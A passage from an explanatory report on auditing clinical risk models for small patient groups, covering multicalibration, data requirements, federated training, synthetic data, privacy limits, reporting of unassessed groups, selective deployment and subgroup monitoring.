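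It is safer to search for groups in a random half of the patients and test those groups in the other half. The group with anaemia and lung disease would then have about 281 patients in the test half, and its margin of error would grow from about 0.03 to 0.04. If its AUROC stayed near 0.81, it would still be far below the minimum, but the result for nursing-facility patients would be borderline.

Some of the low scores may be unavoidable, because patients with both sepsis and respiratory failure are all gravely ill, and it is hard to rank patients whose risks are similar. To check whether more data would help, the team retrained the model with extra patients from the worst group. With 2,000 extra patients, the group's AUROC rose to about that of many of the other 12 groups. But the original model was trained on data from only one of the five hospitals, and the extra patients came from the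 others, so some of the improvement may come from training on data from more hospitals.

### How multicalibration works

AFISP finds groups but doesn't change the model's predictions. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which finds groups and also adjusts the predictions. A model is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if predicted and true risks agree closely in every group, at every level of predicted risk. The groups can overlap, and the collection can be very large, such as every combination of up to four recorded traits.

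The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Sort patients into narrow bands of predicted risk.
2. In each band, compare the average prediction with the observed rate for every group in the collection.
3. If they differ by more than a set tolerance in some group, shift the predictions for that group's patients in that band by the difference.
4. Start again with the new predictions, and stop when no differences exceed the tolerance.

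Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have the event, so the predictions are right on average. The collection has four groups (women, men, patients with limited English and patients with fluent English), and the tolerance is two percentage points.

| Patients | Number | Events | Observed rate | Original prediction | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
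| Women, limited English | 100 | 25 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Men, limited English | 100 | 15 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Women, fluent English | 400 | 40 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Men, fluent English | 400 | 20 | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The 200 patients with limited English had 40 events, a rate of 20%, so the algorithm raises their predictions by ten percentage points. If the hospital offers extra care to patients with a predicted risk above 15%, all 200 now qualify. The correction lowers the average squared difference between predicted and observed rates by 0.01 for these patients. Every correction lowers this error, which can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

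In the next round, women with a prediction of 20% have an observed rate of 25%, and men with the same prediction have a rate of 15%. The algorithm raises the women's prediction by five points and lowers the men's by five. It has now found the combination "women with limited English", which was not in the collection. It can't always find combinations this way. In cases of fairness gerrymandering, the collection has to include them.

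The second-round correction is also less reliable than the first. In the first round, there were 40 events among 200 patients, giving a 95% interval of 15% to 26%, which excludes the original prediction of 10%. In the second, there were 25 events among 100 women, and the interval of 18% to 34% includes the new prediction of 20%. The algorithm may therefore be fitting noise, so developers set a minimum group size to limit this.

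### How much data multicalibration needs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their method works with a number of patients proportional to

log(|*C*|)/(α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Here |*C*| is the number of groups in the collection, α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. The formula shows how the required number of patients grows, but doesn't give an exact number.

If groups are large, the amount of data needed to protect them grows much more slowly than their number. With 91 yes-or-no traits, combinations of up to four traits define about 44 million groups. Protecting all those above a given size takes only about five times as much data as protecting 26 groups of that size. This is because each patient provides evidence about every group they belong to, and the chance of a large error in any one estimate falls very quickly as the sample grows.

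Protecting smaller groups requires more data, because a group with 0.1% of the population supplies only about 10 of every 10,000 records. Halving γ, the group's share of the population, multiplies the number of records required by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. If an auditor splits 26 equal groups into 624, having more groups only doubles the requirement, but their smaller size multiplies it by another 118.

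*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that some of this need for extra data is unavoidable. If the number of groups can grow as the target error ε shrinks, multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ patients, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four. The paper weights each group's error by the group's size, so an error of 10 points in a group with 1% of patients counts as only 0.1 points. A hospital that wants to protect such a group must set a much lower target error.

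Checking 44 million groups one by one would also take a long time. The usual shortcut is to train a second, simpler model to predict the first model's errors. If the second model succeeds, the patients for whom it predicts large errors in one direction are a poorly served group. No known method does this quickly for every kind of group.

Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu used a similar shortcut around the same time, and called the search for such a group "auditing". They wanted equal error rates, or equal shares of positive decisions, across a large collection of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prefer calibration, and give the example of Tay–Sachs disease. Because the disease is more common in Ashkenazi Jewish people, accurate predictions may produce more false alarms in that population, which an audit of error rates would count as unfair.

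### Clinical results

In the largest clinical test, at the Israeli healthcare provider Clalit, Barda and colleagues applied multicalibration to an older US heart-risk score and to FRAX, which predicts bone fractures. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, they used the records of about 1.0 million people for the heart score and 1.1 million for FRAX, and tested the corrected scores on the 30% set aside. They defined groups by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, with at least 5,000 people in each.

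Multicalibration reduced the variance across groups in the ratio between predicted and observed events by 98.8% for the heart score and 95.7% for FRAX. For the middle 60% of groups, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.07 for the heart score and between 0.95 and 1.03 for FRAX. AUROC hardly changed. The results are strong but come from one population, and the minimum group size would exclude many of the groups that are hardest to assess.

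Results were weaker with less data. In the emergency-department study by Lett and colleagues, the algorithm was set to reduce errors to at most one percentage point in the data it corrected. The average error in new adult patients was still 6.5 points, probably in part because small groups inflate this measure.

Developers can also use multicalibration when they have group totals but no individual records. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes how, early in the pandemic, a team adjusted an existing model to match published death rates by age and sex. They had also planned to use death rates for people with other illnesses, but doubted the quality of those figures.

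It is less clear how well such corrections still work when patients or hospitals change. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested this for multiaccuracy, a weaker standard that requires only that predictions be right on average within each group. They note that earlier support for using it under such changes was only theoretical.

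### When it improves on ordinary training

Ordinary training often achieves much of what multicalibration is meant to add. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on datasets with 10 to 20 overlapping groups each. They compared the results with those from uncorrected models and from isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that doesn't use groups. The table shows the calibration error in the worst group, in percentage points, using the original multicalibration algorithm.

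| Model and data | No correction | Isotonic regression | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, survey of medical spending | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple model), same survey | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Language model, online comments | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Neural network, product reviews | 9.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

On tabular data, which most clinical risk models use, multicalibration rarely helped models that were already well calibrated. It helped poorly calibrated ones, but isotonic regression often did nearly as well. The gains were larger for images and text. On tissue images from cancer patients, multicalibration cut the worst-group error of one model from about 7 points to 2.

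The gains are small partly because a correction for a group also lowers the model's overall error, so training tends to find it if the model is flexible enough. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument mathematically. Multicalibration also needs data that the model hasn't already fitted, which leaves less for training. On a mortgage dataset, the split that gave the lowest worst-group error reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. Another difficulty, according to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), is that the algorithms repeatedly round predictions to a limited set of values.

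But for tabular data, Hansen and colleagues mostly defined groups by traits that the models could use as inputs. A model that doesn't use ethnicity, such as PREVENT, can adjust for ethnic groups only through other traits. Multicalibration could correct its predictions for Korean patients, but the hospital would need to know each patient's ethnicity to apply the correction. Applying it would in effect put ethnicity back into the model, with the benefits and objections discussed earlier.

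### Traits that a search can't see

A search can reveal problems that no census category describes. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a mammography model was more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. This remained true after the researchers accounted for race, age and breast density. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities.

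But a search through records can use only the traits it is given. The 91 traits in the AFISP example did not include race or language, so the search could not have identified Korean patients or those with limited English as a group. It also can't find problems that affect patients missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that works badly for people with HIV but is tested at hospitals with few or no such patients.

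Errors in the recorded outcome are harder to detect. In the bone and joint X-rays, the original labels marked only 60% of images with worn joints as abnormal, so some of the predictions counted as errors may have been correct. Real errors can also go unnoticed. The algorithm that used medical costs to choose patients for extra care could have predicted costs accurately in every group and still underestimated how ill Black patients were. Multicalibration would not have fixed this, because it adjusts predictions to match the recorded outcome, which in this case was cost.

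Even a real group can be hard to act on. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes company submissions that analyse performance by patient demographics, scanning equipment and type of disease, and says that these analyses generally require knowing the important groups beforehand. Doctors can use a warning that a product is less reliable on one type of scanner, but not a warning about a cluster of images that a network represents similarly. Patients may not recognise themselves in a group defined as "lung disease and no infection", and community organisations are unlikely to ask whether the problem has been fixed.

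Someone with clinical knowledge therefore needs to review what a search finds. For example, once the radiologist had identified the missing chest drains, a hospital could test the model separately on untreated patients, and doctors would know not to rely on it to rule out a collapsed lung.

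## Act when a group is still too small to assess

The Boston data would contain about 46 events among Korean patients, too few to tell whether a model catches 60% of them or 75%. Partial pooling gives a steadier estimate, but mostly by using data from other patients. The hospital can look for more data on Korean patients, which takes time. Meanwhile, it has to decide what to publish about them and whether to use the model in their care.

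### What extra data would achieve

Data from more patients in a group helps auditors measure a model's performance for that group and helps developers train the model. Quadrupling the number of events halves the margin of error, but the benefit for training is harder to predict because the model also learns about the group from other patients.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for a model's expected error in group *g*:

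error ≈ σ²/*n*_g^p + τ²/*n*^q + δ

Here *n*_g is the number of training patients from the group and *n* is the number across all groups. σ² and τ² determine how much each kind of data matters, and *p* and *q* determine how quickly the benefit of extra patients tapers off. δ is the error that remains however much data the developers collect. If they train a separate model for each group, τ is zero, because patients from other groups don't affect that model's error.

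Suppose a group supplies 400 of 10,000 training patients, with *p* = *q* = ½, σ² = 1, τ² = 5 and δ = 10%.

| Patients added | From the group | In total | Expected error in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10,000 | 20.0% |
| 400 from the group | 800 | 10,400 | 18.4% |
| 1,200 from the group | 1,600 | 11,200 | 17.2% |
| 10,000 from other groups | 400 | 20,000 | 18.5% |

In this invented case, data from 400 of the group's own patients are slightly more useful than data from 10,000 other patients. No amount of data would bring the error below 10%. δ can be high because the model lacks a useful predictor or because staff record the outcome unreliably for this group. Recruiting more patients would not fix either problem.

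Rolf and colleagues also show that favouring small groups can improve average accuracy. If the groups have the same σ and *p*, error over the whole population is lowest when small groups make up a larger share of the training data than of the population, because a few more patients hardly help a group that already has many. With *p* at ½, a group that makes up 2% of the population should supply about 7% of the training data. In their experiments, giving more weight to the few patients already in the data could also help, but changing the mix of patients affected performance more consistently.

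They suggest fitting the formula to a small first sample and using it to decide whom to recruit next. But when Alloula and colleagues later fitted the formula to their own results, the estimates changed greatly with small changes in the data or the fitting method. Some groups, such as men and women in one chest X-ray collection, gained nothing from a larger share of the training data, so there was no curve to fit. A developer with 40 Korean patients is very unlikely to be able to estimate five parameters for them. It is more practical to collect another batch, retrain the model and check whether it improves, although this check needs enough Korean patients to test on.

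### Recruiting patients and sharing data

Collecting more diverse data is the obvious remedy, but it can take years or even decades (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025, *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*). A hospital can recruit only the Korean patients who live near it, but other hospitals may already have the records it needs.

Seven hospitals like the one in Boston would together have about 320 events among Korean patients. If the model's sensitivity were 70% at all of them, combining their data would reduce the margin of error from 13 percentage points to 5. But sensitivity probably differs between hospitals. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, warns that simply merging data from several sites introduces bias, because the sites differ in their patients and ways of working.

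Suppose the true sensitivity for Korean patients varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. The margin of error for the average of the seven hospitals is then about 6 points. The margin for predicting sensitivity at an eighth hospital is about 12 points, hardly better than that hospital would get from 46 events of its own. Pooled data can show that a model generally works for Korean patients, but each hospital still needs some local evidence.

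Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from merging records, but federated training lets them train a shared model while the records stay where they are. A coordinating centre sends the same model to every hospital, and each one trains it on its own patients and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The centre averages these changes, usually counting those from hospitals with more records more heavily, and sends out the updated model for another round. If 50 hospitals each have 20 Korean patients, the model can be trained on all 1,000.

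Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) used federated training at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen covid-19 patients would need. The AUROC was on average 16% higher than for models trained at a single institution. That result covers all patients, so it doesn't show that small ethnic groups gained. Weighting the average by hospital size still lets large groups dominate, and a hospital that records only "Asian" can't contribute to a Korean group. The weight changes can also leak information about individual patients. Tan and Benos recommend federated training to reduce the privacy risks of finer groups, but they offer no evidence about how well it works for those groups.

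Measuring a model's performance across hospitals is simpler than training one across them. To calculate sensitivity for Korean patients, each hospital needs to send only the number of events the model flagged and the number it missed. If those numbers are small enough to identify someone, the hospitals can add random amounts that cancel out in the total, so the auditor sees only the sum. The hospitals should agree in advance on the risk threshold and the definition of the event.

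### Why synthetic patients can't fill the gap

A developer who can't find more patients may be tempted to generate artificial records or images, using a program that learns the patterns in real data and can then produce any number of new examples.

Suppose a dataset has 40 Korean patients, two of whom had the event. The rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 17%. A generator trained on these patients could produce 4,000 artificial ones, 200 of them with the event. The rate would still be 5%, but a standard calculation would give an interval of 4.4% to 5.7%. The extra precision is false, because the generator's only data on Korean patients with the event came from two people.

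The original sample may also lack important cases. If 2% of Korean patients have an unusual form of the disease, there is a 45% chance that none of the 40 has it. The generator can't produce the right symptoms for a form of the disease that is missing from its data. It will probably fill the gap with patterns from other groups, so its artificial Korean patients will resemble other Asian patients. A model tested on them will then appear to work equally well for both groups, whether or not it does for real patients.

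Synthetic data can still help with training when the generator has also learned from other data. For example, it may learn from thousands of unlabelled photographs how skin colour changes the appearance of a rash. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues added generated images to the training data for skin, chest X-ray and tissue classifiers. This improved accuracy and narrowed some gaps between groups. They measured these gains on real images, which is the right way to check them. An auditor should never count synthetic patients toward the events needed to assess a group.

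### What fine categories cost patients

The narrower a group is, the easier it is to identify its members. Dividing Korean patients in Boston by sex, age and insurance would leave an average of about 32 visits per combination, and some combinations would include only one patient. If a published table shows that the only Korean woman over 80 with Medicaid went to intensive care, a neighbour who knows she visited the hospital would learn this private detail.

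Data owners therefore set minimum cell sizes. The agency that runs Medicare, for instance, bars researchers who use its patient data from publishing counts of 1 to 10, or any figure that would let a reader work out such a count by subtraction. These limits conflict with the need for detailed audits. In the intensive-care audit by Noman and colleagues, the median cell had five deaths, so at least half of the 30 cells would fail such a rule.

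The rule can affect even groups that are large enough to assess. At a sensitivity of 80%, a group needs about 55 events before the number of missed cases reaches 11. Publishing only the percentage can still reveal a small count, because a reader who knows that a model caught 90% of 50 cases can work out that it missed five. An exact confidence interval can also reveal the counts. An auditor can round the figures, combine several years of data, or give the full table to a regulator or ethics committee and publish a shorter one.

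Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. The data owner adds random noise to each published figure, so that the result would be nearly as likely whether or not any one person was in the data. The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more noise. For a count in which each person appears once, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε.

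The amount of noise doesn't depend on the count, so it distorts results for small groups far more. The table assumes that ε is 1, the true sensitivity is 70%, and the owner adds noise separately to the numbers of flagged and missed cases.

| Events in the group | Typical sampling error in sensitivity | Typical extra error from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 (other Asian patients in Boston) | 1.4 points | 0.1 points |
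| 46 (Korean patients in Boston) | 7 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 20 points | about 22 points |

Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, which limits each patient's influence and adds noise to every training step. Accuracy falls most for patients who differ from the majority, because the limit and the noise obscure the unusual features the model needs to learn about them. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2021) applied it to hospital records and chest X-rays, and found that large demographic groups gained a disproportionate influence on predictions. Strong privacy protection can therefore undo much of the benefit of recruiting patients from a small group.

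Recruitment also places demands on people. Suppose an auditor wants 5,000 Korean and 5,000 White patients in a city with 10,000 Korean and 400,000 White residents. The auditor must recruit half of the Korean residents but only one in 80 of the White residents. If several research teams do this, they will repeatedly approach the same Korean families. Rolf and colleagues note that targeted data collection can burden a group with surveillance or bypass consent.

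Some communities have good reason to refuse to share their data. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research, and scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Arizona State University settled the resulting dispute in 2010. Tan and Benos recommend involving marginalised communities in the design and evaluation of AI systems. That should include telling them which decision their data will inform, what else researchers may do with it, and what the audit found.

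### How to report a group that is too small

An auditor who can't assess a group should name the group and report that they can't assess it, instead of merging it into "Other". This table shows how a report might look for an invented model that must catch at least 70% of events in every group.

| Group | Visits | Events | Flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
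| Chinese | 5,000 | 300 | 240 | 80% (75% to 84%) | Meets the minimum |
| Korean | 770 | 46 | 32 | 70% (55% to 81%) | Inconclusive |
| Hmong | 50 | Fewer than 11 | Withheld | None | Not assessed |
| Ethnicity not recorded | 2,700 | 160 | 96 | 60% (52% to 67%) | Below the minimum |

Before seeing the results, the auditor should set a rule for labelling a group "not assessed", for example when the interval would be more than 40 points wide. Otherwise the auditor could easily apply the label to groups with embarrassing results. If the auditor assessed a group but withheld the figures for privacy, they should report that instead.

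A report should also count patients for whom the model gave no result. *AI-Ready Multimodal Wearable Biosensors Beyond Glucose*, a 2026 review, warns that accuracy among complete cases can hide inequity when one group is less likely to get a valid result. Suppose a scanner gives a usable reading for 95% of White patients and 70% of Korean patients, and the model detects 80% of cases among patients with usable readings in each group. The model looks equally sensitive in both groups, but it finds 76% of all cases in the White group and 56% in the Korean group.

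Existing standards cover much of this. In 2024, Collins, Moons and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Under it, studies should report the numbers of patients and events, any differences between demographic groups, and performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

Under the STANDING Together recommendations, also from 2024, people who publish a health dataset should document whom it includes, how staff recorded personal traits and which information is missing. Developers who use the dataset should identify in advance which groups are at risk of harm, test how well the model performs for those groups and report the uncertainties that remain. Both standards are voluntary as of late 2026, so a research team can publish a study without following them unless a journal or funder requires it.

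The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what companies should submit when they want to sell an AI device. The agency asks for confidence intervals on all performance estimates. It also asks for results by traits such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity, and by hospital and equipment type. If a device can run at several risk thresholds, the company should give subgroup results for each. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the agency also recommends planning the subgroup analysis before validation.

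Under the FDA guidance, if the data lack a relevant patient characteristic, the company should also explain why and justify using them anyway. The label should describe all known limitations, such as a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. The FDA suggests testing at three or more geographically diverse US sites, which could add patients from groups that are rare at any one site. But three hospitals like the one in Boston would supply only about 140 events among Korean patients.

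The guidance is still a draft, and even the final version won't be legally binding. The FDA put it on the lower-priority "B-list" in an earlier agenda. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, while the final guidance on pulse oximeters is in the second tier. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

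Hospitals buying a product now can ask for the same information in their contracts. If the supplier has no results for a group, the buyer should treat the product's performance for that group as unknown. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about published studies and adds that missing subgroup results do not prove harm.

### Whether to use the model for an unassessed group

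Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, describe three options for a developer whose model may work badly for some groups. The developer can delay the model until it works well for everyone, release it to everyone because it works well for most, or offer it only to the groups it works well for. They call the last option selective deployment and defend it in some cases.

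Their clearest case is breast cancer. For every 100 women with the disease in the United States, one man has it. Researchers at Cambridge used the records of almost a million women to build a model that predicts how patients will fare with different treatments. They left men out because breast cancer differs biologically between the sexes and there are few data on men. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that this was right. Delaying the model would have deprived many women of a useful tool without helping any man, and giving men unreliable predictions could have led to the wrong treatment.

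Vandersluis and Savulescu's harder case is melanoma, a skin cancer about 30 times as common in light-skinned patients as in dark-skinned ones. Google's DermAssist app identifies skin conditions from photographs. The darkest Fitzpatrick skin type appeared in 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model and one of the 4,146 used to validate it. Those few samples had to cover 26 conditions. Vandersluis and Savulescu say that if the app would do dark-skinned patients more harm than good, there is a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned patients while the company urgently gathers more data. If the app does more good than harm for everyone, they would release it to all, with separate accuracy figures for each group.

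One objection is that dark-skinned patients have already suffered from unequal care and shouldn't have to wait again. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply with the philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view, on which benefits to worse-off people count for more but don't outweigh every benefit to others. They want developers to explain the exclusion openly and excluded patients to have easier access to human specialists in the meantime. They also admit that the app's large benefit for light-skinned patients is an assumption.

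The priority view doesn't settle whether to delay, because delay helps the excluded group only if it makes the company collect the missing data sooner. It could well do so, since a company that can already sell its product to most patients has less reason to pay for data on the rest. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge this problem and propose that regulators check whether the exclusion has a good scientific reason and whether the company carries out its plan to end it. Without an enforceable deadline, an exclusion meant to be temporary could last for the life of the product.

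Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) discuss the same three choices in *Generalization*. They warn that excluding patients could compound injustice if it repeatedly affects groups that are already marginalised, and they are more concerned about exclusion based on social categories than on biological differences. Vandersluis, who works for the drug company GSK as well as Oxford, co-wrote both papers, so the papers are not independent support for the idea.

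Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, object that the evidence for selective deployment usually comes too early. Models tend to look their best during development, so it is premature to conclude from a good result at that stage that a model works for a group. The benefit used to justify excluding other groups may be much smaller in practice. They find it especially worrying when a model fails some groups even under these favourable conditions, because it may have learned superficial patterns instead of the causes of disease.

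This is a good reason to demand better evidence, but it counts at least as much against releasing the model to everyone. Gallifant and colleagues recommend a period of silent evaluation, in which the model makes predictions for real patients but doctors don't see them, so the predictions can't influence treatment. The hospital can then compare the predictions with what happened. A small group will still have too few events, however. If three patients have the event each quarter, a six-month silent evaluation will record six events.

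Selective deployment also assumes that staff can tell which group a patient belongs to. This is usually easy for sex, but harder for ethnicity when it is mixed or unrecorded. Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest using software to detect unusual patients or uncertain predictions, though they concede that such tools may be unreliable. If the patients at risk cannot practicably be excluded, they favour delaying deployment for everyone.

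Fine categories make this harder still. The median ethnic group in Boston had about 1,900 visits, which would include 114 events at the average rate. A hospital that used a model only for groups with at least 115 events would exclude about half of the 26 groups. If it had recorded only four broad categories, it would exclude nobody, although it would know less about its patients. Such a strict rule gives developers a reason to use broad categories. A regulator could avoid this by requiring results for a fixed list of fine groups, so that developers gain nothing by merging them.

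The case for exclusion is also weaker for Korean patients in Boston than for men with breast cancer. Vandersluis and Savulescu limit their argument to conditions that are rare in the excluded group, and say that common ones such as diabetes raise different questions. Heart attacks and sepsis are not rare among Korean patients, and other hospitals hold many of the records that this one lacks.

Whether patients in a small group would be better off with the model than without it matters more than whether it works equally well for them. Suppose doctors now notice 60% of Korean patients who are about to deteriorate, and the model flags 32 of 46, or 70%. The interval of 55% to 81% includes 60%, so the model might be worse than the doctors, which is a real risk if it replaces their judgement. If it only adds alerts to what they already do, they are unlikely to miss patients they would otherwise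 have caught, as long as they don't become less watchful when no alert sounds. The main drawback is then false alarms, which the hospital can measure precisely even in a fairly small group.

*Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings* proposes a similar approach, in which the hospital uses the model for everyone but adds safeguards for under-represented groups. For example, a second doctor could review every Korean patient whom the model rates as low risk. This avoids excluding anyone, but it takes staff time, and the safeguards need testing too.

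| Decision | When it makes most sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model for the group, with safeguards | It adds to normal care, and false alarms do little harm | Staff trust it too much, and a failure goes unnoticed |
| Use it only for assessed groups | It replaces a human judgement, staff can identify the group, and normal care is good | The exclusion becomes permanent |
| Withhold it from everyone | Errors are dangerous and staff can't identify the patients at risk | Patients who would have benefited lose out |

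### What monitoring can detect

A hospital may release a model before assessing every group and promise to monitor the results. Monitoring is necessary anyway, because patients and treatments change. But it divides the data by time as well as by group, which makes small groups even smaller.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) could compare only Black and White patients by race, even with a national dataset of 1,739,666 operations on US veterans. That is more than four times as many records as in the Boston data. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days, then measured each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Splitting the data into quarters left the other racial groups too small to compare.

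The study's totals show why. The table divides each group's operations evenly over the 39 quarters and applies the average rate of each outcome.

| Group | Operations per quarter | Readmissions | Pneumonia cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29,900 | 2,530 | 700 | 290 |
| Black | 7,340 | 620 | 170 | 71 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 505 | 43 | 12 | 5 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 292 | 25 | 7 | 3 |

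The model that predicts death initially caught 82% of deaths. Suppose this fell to 60% for one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, an auditor would need data on about 28 deaths in that group. Collecting it would take little more than a week for White patients, five weeks for Black patients and two and a half years for Native American patients. It would take longer if the auditor weren't sure that the model had caught 82% of deaths in that group to begin with.

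Longer periods would have made some comparisons possible. A year of data includes about 100 readmissions among Native American patients, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about nine percentage points. The monitoring period can vary by group and outcome. An auditor can report quarterly for large groups and yearly for small ones, or keep a running total and raise an alarm when it passes a preset limit.

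The larger groups did show changes that a single audit would have missed. Accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three models. The team also tested automatic updates, which recalibrated a model whenever its predictions for the whole population drifted too far from the observed rates. For pneumonia, the updates improved accuracy for Black and White patients but did not close the gap between them. For readmission, they returned the gap between men and women to about its original size.

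An auditor should monitor each group's performance as well as the gaps between groups, because a gap can narrow when the model gets worse for one group. The original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating the model improved calibration more for men, which widened the gap again. Men had ten times as many operations as women, so they largely determined when the model needed an update and what the update changed.

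For a very small group, reading the records may be more useful than calculating a rate. If the group has three deaths a quarter, a doctor can review all of them, along with every case in which a patient's condition worsened without a warning. Two missed cases prove nothing statistically, but if both patients had described their symptoms through an interpreter, the hospital would know to examine interpreted conversations next.
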